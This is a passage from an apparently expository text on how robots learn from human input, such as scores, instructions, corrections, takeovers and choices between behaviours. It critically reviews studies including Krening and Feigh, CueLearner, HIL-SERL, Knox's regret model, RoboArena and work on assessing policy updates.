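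| Number of actions | Bits in an accurate instruction | Average bits in an accurate label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 2.81 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 4.32 | 0.29 |

When the robot has only two actions to choose from, a right-or-wrong score and an instruction are equally informative, because "wrong" means "do the other one". With more actions, an instruction rules out more alternatives than a score, which usually just confirms that a random choice was bad.

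The gap also narrows as the robot learns. Suppose it assigns a 90% probability to one of the four actions being best and divides the rest equally among the other three. On average, an instruction then conveys 0.63 bits, and a label on the most likely action conveys 0.47.

### When the teacher can't give a good instruction

These figures assume that the teacher is never wrong, but naming the best action is usually harder than recognising a bad one. If a person names the correct action only half the time, and the mistakes are spread evenly over the other three, an instruction conveys 0.21 bits, about a quarter of what an accurate label conveys. The person would have to be right about three times in four for an instruction to convey as much as the label.

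Even someone who knows what the robot should do may not be able to express it. The TurtleBot in the COACH experiments acted too quickly for anyone to name each action. A robot arm may have to move several joints at once, and few people could say how many degrees each joint should turn.

The robot also has to understand the instruction. Najar and colleagues point out that programming the meanings of instructions in advance takes engineering skill and forces people to use signals that somebody else chose. Their robot learns what each gesture means by combining the evidence from every situation in which the person uses it. The gesture can then show the robot what to do in situations where it hasn't yet found the right action itself. This made learning faster both in simulation and on a real robot.

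Guidance can also be harder to give when the robot's body differs from the teacher's. In *Effect of human guidance and state space size on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Suay and Chernova (2011) taught a small humanoid robot, Nao, to sort objects into two cups. Each hand could reach only one cup, so if the robot picked up an object with the wrong hand, it had to put the object down and pick it up with the other. A person, who could reach either cup with either hand, might easily give an instruction that the robot couldn't use, but could see at once whether the object had landed in the right cup.

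### Criticism against "go left"

*Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019) compared criticism with advice by having 24 people, aged 18 to 62, teach with both. Half started with criticism and half with advice. In their game, Radiation World, the learner had to find an injured person and reach the exit while avoiding radiation.

For criticism, people commented freely on what the learner had just done, with remarks such as "That's great" or "That is a bad idea". Software transcribed the speech and classified each comment as positive or negative. The learner used Advise, the policy-shaping method described earlier. For advice, people used only the words "up", "down", "left" and "right". The learner immediately moved in that direction for a set number of steps. It stored the advice and followed it again whenever it returned to the same place, unless the person gave a new instruction.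 Where it had no advice, it used the same reinforcement learning algorithm as the criticism learner.

People spent less time training the learner that took advice (p = 0.0008). It earned more reward on average (p < 0.001) and needed fewer steps per attempt (p = 0.004). People also found it less frustrating (p = 0.005) and rated it more intelligent, quicker to respond and clearer in how it used their input. The number of messages they gave the two learners did not differ significantly (p = 0.26).

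The last result doesn't show that the two methods took equal effort, though Krening and Feigh conclude that they did. With 24 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, and counting messages doesn't measure how hard it was to think of them.

The larger problem is that the experiment changed the algorithm as well as the type of feedback. An instruction could control several steps, but a criticism applied to only one. The learner that took instructions always followed stored advice, while Advise, which took criticism, only made the approved action more likely. Sorting free speech into praise and criticism may also have introduced errors that didn't arise with the four fixed words used for instructions.

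Speech errors aren't the whole explanation. In a simulation, a program gave both learners accurate messages based on the same list of correct actions, and the learner that took advice on 20% of steps still learned faster than the one that received criticism on 98%. But the learners still differed in obedience, and a learner that does exactly what an accurate teacher tells it will naturally do well.

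Obedience also lets people decide how the robot should do a task. In another simulation, two instructions, each followed for five steps, took the learner along the shortest route in 10 steps, for a reward of 102. Four instructions took it along a route that kept away from the radiation in 12 steps, for a reward of 100. Ordinary reinforcement learning would eventually settle on the shorter route, whatever the teacher wanted. But an obedient learner can't use its own experience to override a bad instruction, so it will repeat the mistake until the person corrects it.

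### How much of the frustration comes from being ignored

One participant explained the frustration with criticism by saying "I felt powerless to direct future actions". Feigh and Krening (2018), in *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning*, report this comment and a second experiment that helps to explain it. Another 24 people, none of whom had worked with machine learning, each trained four learners with the same four spoken directions. The learners differed only in how they responded:

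- One followed each instruction for five steps.
- One followed it for a single step.
- One decided at random whether to follow it.
- One waited two seconds before following it for five steps.

People found the first learner the least frustrating and the delayed learner the most frustrating. The delayed learner also scored worst for clarity and perceived intelligence. The first learner earned more reward than the delayed and random learners, in less time and with less input.

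The person gave the same message in all four cases, so the differences must have come from how the algorithm used it. Feigh and Krening compare the random learner to policy shaping, which also turns a person's input into a probability instead of a command. People in the first experiment may therefore have been frustrated with criticism partly because the learner seemed to disobey. A robot that visibly reacted to criticism, as Sophie did when she undid a punished action, might have done better in the comparison.

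### Accuracy and willingness to continue

Bignold and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, focused on the teachers. They had ten people judge a learner's actions and another ten recommend actions. The people who recommended actions gave more accurate advice, gave more of it in each attempt, and were willing to help longer. They also felt that the learner followed their advice better.

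Telling the learner what to do is harder than scoring its actions, but it produced more accurate answers, possibly because of timing. If someone says "wrong" half a second late, the learner may apply the label to a different action. "Go left" is often still good advice half a second later, because the best direction changes less often than the learner's choices do. Scoring also takes two steps, since the person has to notice what the learner did and compare it with what it should have done.

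The evidence is thin, however. Each group had only ten people, and the researchers used a significance threshold of 0.1146, more than twice the usual 0.05. They also didn't compare how well the learners performed, so the experiment can't show that the more accurate advice led to better learning.

Time spent teaching is also hard to compare across experiments. Bignold and colleagues treat longer sessions as a sign of greater engagement. In Krening and Feigh's experiment, people spent less time giving advice than criticism, and this counted in favour of advice. Participants stopped when the learner did what they wanted or when they gave up, so a short session could mean either. The higher reward suggests that it mostly meant the learner had succeeded. Neither experiment followed people for weeks, so neither shows whether people would keep giving advice more steadily than they gave feedback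 to Cobot, which dwindled over five months.

In a master's thesis, Kircher tested several combinations of human input and task reward, and advice worked better than feedback in most of the experiments with real people. Results from three separate projects therefore favor advice, although none of the projects separated the effect of the message from the effect of how the algorithm used it.

### Which is more work?

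Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, removed the learner and measured only the teacher's effort. They had 72 people teach a simulated spacecraft to land between two flags. Each person tried four ways of teaching: flying the craft with four keys, giving a recorded flight a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, picking the better of two flights, and marking the best part of a flight with a slider. While teaching, they also had to press a key whenever a coloured circle turned pink. Slow reactions were a sign that teaching was taking up their attention.

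People reacted more slowly when flying than when giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so demonstrating took more attention than scoring. But they didn't rate flying as significantly harder, they were equally confident in both, and they ranked flying first of the four methods. In a similar experiment with photo captions, another 72 people preferred giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to writing a caption themselves.

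Marking the best part of a flight was the hardest and most frustrating method, and it took the longest. So when a designer can't work out which action a score refers to (the credit assignment problem), asking the person to mark the action gives them a difficult task.

Flying with four keys is also much simpler than steering most robots. Mathewson and Pilarski (2017), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, were interested in artificial limbs, which can have more joints than the wearer can control with clear muscle signals. A robot that learns from the wearer could handle some of those movements, but the wearer would have to control the limb and score it at the same time.

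One study tested whether people can both score a robot's actions and guide them by having 13 people work with a simulated Nao robot. The robot's right arm bent and straightened automatically, and the robot had to learn to copy the movement with its left elbow. Each person flexed a wrist whenever the right arm bent, while an armband measured their muscle activity. The robot used this signal as part of the information for choosing its next movement, but the signal didn't move the left elbow directly. The person could also press keys to send +1 or −0.5, which the algorithm added to a programmed reward for matching the two arms.

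Each participant tried three conditions in random order: giving the muscle signal, giving feedback while a program supplied the muscle signal, and doing both. The conditions did not differ significantly in how well the robot learned, how accurate the muscle signals were, or how much feedback people gave. The researchers still suggest that people gave less feedback when they also had to control the robot, and several participants said it was hard to concentrate on both.

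People gave noticeably less feedback just as the robot's arm changed position, because they were busy adjusting their own muscles. If this holds for other tasks, a person who both steers and scores the robot will tend to stop giving feedback when it is doing something new. The study had only 13 people, too few to show that steering and scoring don't interfere with each other. The programmed reward was also informative enough for the robot to learn the task without any human feedback, which left little room for the conditions to differ.

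In an experiment by Senft and colleagues, 40 people taught the robot in Sophie's Kitchen with both SPARC, which gave them full control, and Thomaz and Breazeal's method, which combines a reward button with guidance. Because the second method already includes guidance, SPARC's advantage over it is not clear evidence that control is better than scores alone.

### Does guidance matter more in a larger task?

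If instructions help by narrowing the search, they should help more when there is more to search. Suay and Chernova tested this with the Nao that sorted objects into cups. In the smaller version, the robot classified each object as plain or patterned, which gave 360 possible states. In the larger version, it described each object by four visual features, which gave 6,480 states.

The teacher supplied all the reward, with none programmed for sorting correctly. In half the trials, the teacher could also click on part of a camera image to limit the robot's next action to a few options. The clicks never narrowed the choice to a single action, so they gave weaker guidance than "go left".

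| Average per trial | Small task, reward only | Small task, reward and guidance | Large task, reward only | Large task, reward and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time (minutes) | 18 | 14 | 55 | 31 |
| Actions | 135 | 82 | 367 | 201 |
| Different states visited | 22 | 11 | 69 | 43 |
| Guidance messages | 0 | 44 | 0 | 114 |

Guidance clearly helped in both versions, as it had in Sophie's Kitchen. Suay and Chernova also conclude that it helped more in the larger task. Training time fits that conclusion, falling by 22% in the small task and 44% in the large one. But the number of actions fell by similar amounts, 39% and 45%, and the number of states visited fell more in the small task (48%) than in the large one (38%). With three trials per condition, all taught by one researcher, these differences could easily be chance.

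In the large task, guidance saved 166 actions and 24 minutes, but the teacher had to send 114 more messages. That is probably worthwhile for a robot that takes more than nine seconds per action, but it might not be for a fast simulated learner.

This study is too narrow to show that guiding exploration is the most natural and sample-efficient approach to interactive reinforcement learning, which is the claim Arzate Cruz and Igarashi cite it for. Its only teacher was an expert following fixed rules about when to help, so it didn't test what comes naturally to other people. It also compared guidance plus reward only with reward alone, not with other ways of using human input.

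### "More to the left"

People who can't name the best action can often tell which way to change the one they just saw. A *relative correction* gives the direction of the change but not its size. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) presents a method based on corrections such as "more to the left".

The method works in stages. First the robot tries random actions, and the person gives a correction for each or says that the action is already right. A neural network, φ, then learns to predict the correction for any state s and action a. When the robot later proposes an action, the network adjusts it repeatedly:

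a_new = a + φ(s, a).

The adjustments stop when they become very small or reach a set limit. If the robot is heading 40 degrees too far to the right and the network has learned to correct by 20 degrees at a time, two adjustments put it on course. The person never has to say "40 degrees", and doesn't have to be there, because the network now makes the corrections.

During training, the robot uses these corrections in every second attempt and explores on its own in the rest. All of the reward comes from the programmed task. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot received +10 for reaching a goal, −10 for a collision and 0 otherwise. In the other, a simulated billiards player received 1 for each shot that pocketed a ball.

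With 500 to 1,000 corrections, the billiards player needed about a third fewer training steps than with no help. The walking robot learned very little from the programmed reward alone, but learned to reach the goal with 350 to 500 corrections. Schiavi and colleagues also trained a helper from scores that marked each action as good or bad. This took five times as many scores as corrections in billiards, and almost ten times as many for the walking robot.

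This comparison comes closer than the others to testing the message by itself. In both cases, a network learned from the labels and then guided the robot's exploration, so neither the scores nor the corrections entered the reward. The amount of information in each message also helps explain the result. In billiards, a score was positive only if the shot was within 5 degrees of the right one. A shot in a random direction meets that standard about once in 36 tries, so a score conveys about 0.18 bits on average. "Left" or "right" conveys about 1 bit, five to six times as much.

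The same calculation doesn't work for the walking robot. Its scores were positive within 20 degrees of the right direction, so each carried about 0.5 bits. Corrections should then have been only twice as efficient, but they were almost ten times as efficient. A correction may be easier for a network to use than its information content suggests, because it points towards the answer from wherever the robot is.

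The teachers in these comparisons were programs that always knew the right answer. Schiavi and colleagues also gave 500 corrections themselves, choosing between "clockwise", "counterclockwise" and "already optimal", in under 40 minutes, or about five seconds each. The resulting policy took a real four-legged robot through several obstacle courses with few collisions. But they didn't test how many scores a person would have needed for the same result, or how often ordinary people get the direction wrong.

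Relative corrections did less well than full demonstrations for the walking robot, which needed only 50 to 100 demonstrations. The simple rule of heading towards the goal worked well in that task, and a few examples were enough to convey it. In billiards, where no such rule was available, corrections did as well as demonstrations or slightly better.

People can also use corrections to change a robot that has already learned its task. When the researchers rotated the walking robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees, its success rate fell from 93% to 72%, and 500 corrections raised it to 82%. In another test, they used about 500 corrections to teach it to pass obstacles on a chosen side. It then did so in 96% of cases, up from 48%, and still reached its goal about as often as before. This preference was not part of any programmed reward, so the corrections both defined part of the task and helped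 the robot do it.

Larger changes were harder. In a new building with doorways and narrow corridors, the robot succeeded 68% of the time without corrections. With corrections of any size allowed, success fell to 61% and collisions rose from 4% to 21%. A perfect adviser that could also make corrections of any size raised success to 93%, so the right actions were available, but the network hadn't learned to choose them. Small corrections suit a robot that is already roughly right, but if the way out is behind it, a slight turn may only take it further along the wrong wall.

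### Taking over from the robot

A person can also take over the controls. In HIL-SERL, which Jianlan Luo and colleagues introduced in 2024, a person watches a robot arm practise jobs such as assembling parts of a car dashboard. When the arm gets stuck or is about to make a mistake, the person steers it out of trouble with a small controller and then lets go. The person corrects the arm's movements, while the reward comes from a separate network that judges from camera images whether the job is done.

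The robot learns from the person's movements in the same way as from its own. It raises the value of a correction that leads to success, and if the person steers the arm into a worse position, it eventually learns that from the lack of reward.

Most of the robots reached near-perfect success after one to two and a half hours of practice. Without demonstrations or corrections, the same learning algorithm failed on the tasks Luo and colleagues used for this comparison. They also compared HIL-SERL with imitation learning, which copies what the person does and uses no reward. On average, HIL-SERL succeeded about twice as often and finished 1.8 times as fast.

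Without human help, the robot never finished the task, so a reward for finishing was of little use. Human corrections got it to the goal. The reward then let it discard people's mistakes and find quicker ways to do the job, which is why it did better than a robot that only imitated people.

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, combined the two differently in RECAP, the method it used in November 2025 to train its π*0.6 model. People mark whether each attempt succeeded, and a network learns from these results to predict how well an attempt is going. The algorithm then sorts actions by whether they did better or worse than predicted. This comparison is a version of advantage. People also take over when the robot makes a mistake, and the algorithm treats their corrections as better than what the robot would have done.

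The company reported that the method more than doubled the number of jobs completed per hour on some of its hardest tasks, which included making espresso and folding laundry. That figure compares the robot before and after the whole process, so it doesn't show how much the corrections contributed. RECAP relies more on the skill of the person correcting the robot than HIL-SERL does, because it treats every correction as an improvement.

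ROVE, the 2026 method for humanoid robots, doesn't rely on that assumption. But both ROVE and EvoHIL still need a reward or some other judgement of the result, so neither is evidence that corrections can replace scoring altogether.

None of these studies tests whether a person's time is better spent scoring or correcting. In HIL-SERL, a network does nearly all the scoring during training. A fair test would split people into two groups and give everyone an hour to teach the same robot with the same programmed reward. One group would press "correct" or "wrong", and the other would take over the controls. CueLearner's simulated comparison comes closest to this, and corrections did better in it on tasks with many possible actions.

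Taking over from the robot also scores its recent actions. Someone who grabs the controls as a gripper drifts away from a socket shows the robot a better movement and signals that the last few movements were bad. The preference-calibrated method from 2026 uses that signal. When the person does not take over, their inaction is as ambiguous as silence from someone with a reward button.

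## Is choosing between two behaviours better than scoring one?

A person who can't say what a robot should have done, or whether a run deserves a 6 or a 7, may still be able to tell which of two runs went better. In a *behaviour comparison*, the person watches two stretches of robot behaviour, or two policies, and picks the better one. Metz and colleagues class this as evaluative feedback, like a score, because it concerns behaviour the person has already seen. The person doesn't have to use a scale, but the comparison doesn't specify what the robot should do next.

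### How choices become a reward

Designers usually turn choices into a reward with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two clips of behaviour, A and B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)],

where R_A and R_B are the rewards summed over each clip. If the rewards in clip A add up to 3 and those in clip B add up to 2, the probability of choosing A is 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or 73%.

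The learning algorithm is given the choices but not the rewards, so it uses the formula in reverse. It starts with an estimated reward for every action in every state, adds up the estimates for each clip, and adjusts them to make the person's choices more probable. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability of the person's choice, as in Deep Policy Shaping. With totals of 3 and 2, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Repeating this over many choices produces a reward function.

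A person can therefore teach only by choosing between behaviours and still end up with a robot that maximises a reward. The person gives comparisons, but the robot still interprets them in terms of reward, which is the interpretation that caused trouble with the reward button.

### What do people judge when they choose?

The formula needs a total for each clip, and most designers use the reward the robot collects during it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that people judge clips by something other than that reward.

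Suppose a robot is four steps from a goal worth 10 and receives no other reward. In one clip it takes a step towards the goal, and in another it takes a step away. The robot earns no reward in either clip, so the formula predicts that a person has a 50% chance of choosing each one. Most people would surely choose the clip where the robot moves towards the goal.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge *regret*, which is how far an action falls short of the best one available. Regret is the negative of the advantage, measured against the best possible policy instead of the robot's current one. With a discount factor of 0.75, being four steps from the goal is worth 10 × 0.75³ = 4.22. Stepping towards the goal keeps all of that value, so its regret is 0. Stepping away is worth 2.37, so its regret is 1.85. Using negative regret in the formula instead of collected reward gives an 86% chance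 of choosing the robot that heads for the goal.

Judging clips by collected reward can also favour the wrong one. Knox and colleagues describe a car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost reward, so a person who judged by collected reward alone would prefer the first.

To find out which account fits real choices, the researchers taught people the rules of a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Moving a van cost money, reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. People then compared pairs of short routes. Excluding anyone who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

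They scored each account by its average penalty for predicting those choices. Random guessing had a penalty of 0.69, collected reward 0.62 and regret 0.57. These penalties correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57% for the answer the person gave. Regret predicted better, but neither account predicted well, partly because people could also answer "same", and every prediction gets a penalty of at least 0.69 on those answers.

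A second analysis is more convincing. Among pairs of routes whose collected rewards differed by the same amount, people still tended to prefer the route that left the van better placed, so collected reward can't explain that tendency.

The robot also learned from fewer choices with regret, the better account. Both accounts led to nearly optimal driving when the algorithm had about 180 choices or more, but regret did so more often with about 20 to 90. The researchers had gathered some of the choices specifically to help the collected-reward account, and without those choices it produced a policy worse than driving at random.

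However, the regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision. Knox and colleagues tested that assumption to some extent with a game in which bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was hard to work out. But they told everyone exactly what each event was worth. Someone judging a robot that handles unfamiliar machinery may be able to see only whether it has damaged anything so far.

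### When regret passes for reward

Collected reward has another weakness. In the corridor, a reward of -1 for every step, towards or away from the goal, means the robot should finish quickly, while a reward of +1 means it should loop forever. Yet both rewards predict the same choices between clips of equal length, because adding 2 to every step raises both clips' totals equally. An algorithm that assumes people judge clips by collected reward can't tell from such choices which reward is right.

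In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when people choose between behaviours by regret but the algorithm assumes they choose by collected reward. The algorithm then learns the negative of each action's regret and gives it to the robot as a reward.

In the corridor, a step forward has a regret of 0. A step back has a regret of 2, because it wastes one step and the robot needs another to return. If the algorithm learns these values exactly, the robot receives 0 for going forward and −2 for going back. It loses 2 each time it steps back and forth, so it heads for the goal. It may learn faster than from the original reward, because each action's reward immediately shows whether the action was right.

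But the choices don't determine the overall level of the learned values. If they all come out 1.5 too high, a step forward earns 1.5 and a step back loses 0.5. Each round trip then earns 1, so a robot that looks far enough ahead will go back and forth and never finish the task.

The same values would cause no trouble if the robot took the action with the highest value. Going forward has a value of 1.5 and going back has −0.5, so the robot would go forward, and adding the same constant to both wouldn't change that. The person's choices and the learned values are the same either way, but the robot reaches the goal only if it treats the values as ratings of actions.

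Knox and colleagues tested this on small simulated grids, with a program making the choices according to regret. In only 75 of 1,080 runs did performance differ between treating the learned values as reward and treating them as ratings. In 73 of those 75, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether the best loop had a positive total and whether the task should end. The mistake is often harmless, which may help to explain why the standard method has worked so well.

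Designers who want to keep a reward function can reduce the danger by including clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. This approximately fixes the level of the learned values. Designers who don't need a reward function can have the robot take the highest-rated action, or they can use contrastive preference learning, which Joey Hejna and colleagues derived from the regret account in 2023. Contrastive preference learning learns a policy directly from the choices, so the algorithm doesn't have to recalculate the best possible values whenever its estimate of the reward changes.

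### Changing what the person means

When an algorithm misreads people's choices, a designer can change the algorithm or try to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using the same kind of delivery game.

The easiest method was to reword the question. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes moved people's choices slightly towards collected reward (p < 0.05). Asking about decision-making moved them towards regret, but this shift was smaller and not significant.

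Training had a larger effect. People who learned to calculate collected reward or regret, and practised choosing by it, followed it more closely than people without the training (p < 0.01 for each). But the algorithm that assumed people choose by collected reward learned a worse reward function from those trained to do so than from the untrained group, even though the trained group's choices fitted its assumption better. The researchers think this happened because such choices can't identify the reward function.

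They also trained people in the delivery game and then had them judge behaviours in a different game, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth. Training in collected reward carried over, but training in regret did not, possibly because calculating regret had tired them. Still, untrained people's choices fitted regret better than the trained people's choices fitted collected reward. People seem to judge decisions by default, and it takes effort to get them to judge collected reward instead.

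These groups had only nine or ten people each. The statistical tests compared individual choices, not people, so they may overstate how reliably the effects would appear in a new group.

### Choices against ratings

A rating can carry more information than a choice. A choice between two clips conveys at most 1 bit, while a rating from 1 to 10 can convey up to 3.3 bits. Putting ten clips in order takes at least 22 choices, because there are about 3.6 million possible orders. Ten ratings could also put them in order if no two were equal, and the person would have to watch each clip only once.

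Scoring has that advantage only if a 7 means the same thing throughout the session, and the inconsistent ratings in the GUIDE recordings make that doubtful. Choosing between two clips avoids this problem because the person judges both by the same standard, even if that standard has changed since the last pair.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings, choices and four other kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and road traffic. A program used the true reward to generate a large set of answers of each kind. The algorithm learned from ratings by matching each clip's predicted total reward to its score, and from choices by using the Bradley–Terry formula. Robots trained on different kinds of feedback often performed comparably well, but neither ratings nor choices generally performed best. The best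 results mostly came from descriptions, which assign a value to a cluster of similar situations and actions.

The simulated answers leave out the main reasons to prefer one kind of feedback over the other. The program's ratings never drifted, and it skipped the hard choices between clips with nearly equal rewards. The paper notes that designers favour choices because they assume people find them easier, which a simulation can't test.

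A theoretical result also favours choices, though over corrections and demonstrations rather than ratings. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that choices can narrow down the possible reward functions further. A correction compares two runs that begin in the same state, while a person can choose between runs that begin anywhere. But the proof concerns everything a person could reveal by comparing all possible runs, so it doesn't show that one choice teaches more than one correction.

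### When the score and the choice disagree

One project on real robots provides a more direct comparison, because it asked the same people for both a score and a choice. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities tested seven general-purpose policies on robot arms. For each test, an evaluator set up a task and ran two policies without knowing which they were, restoring the scene between runs. The evaluator then scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100, chose the better one and explained why.

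In 11% of these paired evaluations, the evaluator either preferred the policy with the lower score or had a preference even though the scores were equal. The explanations describe differences that the scores did not capture. In one test, both policies finished the task, but one succeeded on the first attempt while the other dropped a computer mouse too early and had to pick it up again. In another, both let go of a cup, but one then kept grabbing at it.

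This doesn't necessarily mean choices are more informative than ratings in general, because the score measured only how far the robot got, while evaluators could base their choice on anything. A rating of overall quality might also have captured the hesitant movements and repeated grabs. Such details matter for a household robot, and a designer who asks only about progress will miss them.

Preferences and scores both produced good rankings of the seven policies. Atreya and colleagues compared these with a reference ranking based on 4,284 runs, in which evaluators scored every policy on every task. Average progress scores from the paired tests came close to the reference. A version of the Bradley–Terry formula that allowed for differences between tasks gave the most accurate ranking, and the ordinary formula did less well. A very easy or very hard task reveals little about which policy is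 better, and the ordinary formula treats that as noise.

The reference ranking came from progress scores, which should have given scoring an advantage, so the success of choices is more impressive. But the evaluators were ranking policies that had already been trained, and no robot learned from their answers, so the experiment can't show whether choices or scores would have trained a better robot.

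### Comparing groups of clips

Choosing between two clips may be easy, but a robot needs many choices to learn from. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. The training took 900 choices, collected in less than an hour, or under four seconds each on average.

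Kompatscher and colleagues tried to get more information from each answer by letting people compare groups of clips. Their program arranges the clips in a circular chart with similar behaviours close together. The person selects two groups, removes any clips that don't belong, and picks the better group. If one group has five clips and the other three, the program turns the answer into five pairs, so that every clip appears at least once. Using every possible pair (15 in this example) often left the robot stuck with a mediocre policy.

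Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning trained the one-legged robot to move forward, using both this program and ordinary choices between two behaviours. They spent 21 minutes giving feedback with each method.

| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Choices obtained | baseline | 86.7% more |
| Choices that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1043 |

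The researchers don't claim statistical significance for the difference in reward, because the sample was small. The group program produced the better robot in seven of the ten sessions, and a result at least that favourable would occur 17% of the time if the methods were equally good. People rated the group program as more efficient and more useful, but harder to use. The person who trained the best robot did so with groups, but found pairs "less cognitively demanding".

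Mistakes make the feedback less informative with either method. If errors are spread evenly across the choices, an error rate of 12.8% cuts the most information a choice between two behaviours can convey from 1 bit to about 0.45 bits.

In a simulation, Kompatscher and colleagues gave both methods the same number of pairs. Groups did worse than ordinary pairs when the program selected what to compare (p = 0.035), so five pairs from one answer evidently contain less information than five separate judgements. Groups did slightly better when the simulated person selected what to compare, but the difference wasn't significant. That simulated person knew the true reward of every clip and used it to choose a good spread of comparisons, which no real person could do. The clearest advantage of groups is therefore that people can make more choices in the same time.

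### Can people tell whether the robot has improved?

People can also compare whole policies, such as a robot's behaviour before and after it learns from their feedback. This lets them reject a harmful update however they taught the robot, but only if they can recognise that the update is harmful.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested this with 280 people recruited online. A simulated agent moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, people watched it play and corrected its mistakes. The program then proposed a replacement, the policy from a ready-made set that best matched the corrections. It warned everyone that an update could make the agent worse.

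One group received each update automatically. The others saw the old and new policies demonstrated side by side and chose which to keep. Depending on the group, the demonstration took place on the grid where participants had just given corrections, on a random grid, or on the grid where the two policies' scores differed most.

Updates helped less often than they appeared to. In the group that received updates automatically, 74% of them improved the agent's score on the grid where people had given corrections, but only 65% improved its average score over 18 different grids.

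When an update made the agent worse on average, people who saw the familiar grid chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. People who saw the grid with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time (p = 0.0002). The familiar grid was better for judging improvements on that grid alone, where people who saw it recognised 89.8% of helpful updates, against 77.7% for those who saw the grid with the largest difference.

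People who saw demonstrations in the familiar grid agreed more strongly that the demonstrations helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent, although they were worse at spotting harmful updates. If a robot shows its owner the corrected behaviour in the same kitchen, the owner may therefore trust it without realising that it now fails in the next room.

Solomon and colleagues found the most revealing grid by calculating both policies' scores from the game's known reward. A designer can't do this if the person's feedback is the only definition of the task. The robot could instead look for situations where the old and new policies act most differently, but those differences might be harmless. The experiment didn't test whether showing such situations would help people as much. The agents were ready-made policies on a small grid, and people knew exactly what each ball was worth.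 Judging an update to a real robot is likely to be harder, with no agreed score and only a few demonstrations.
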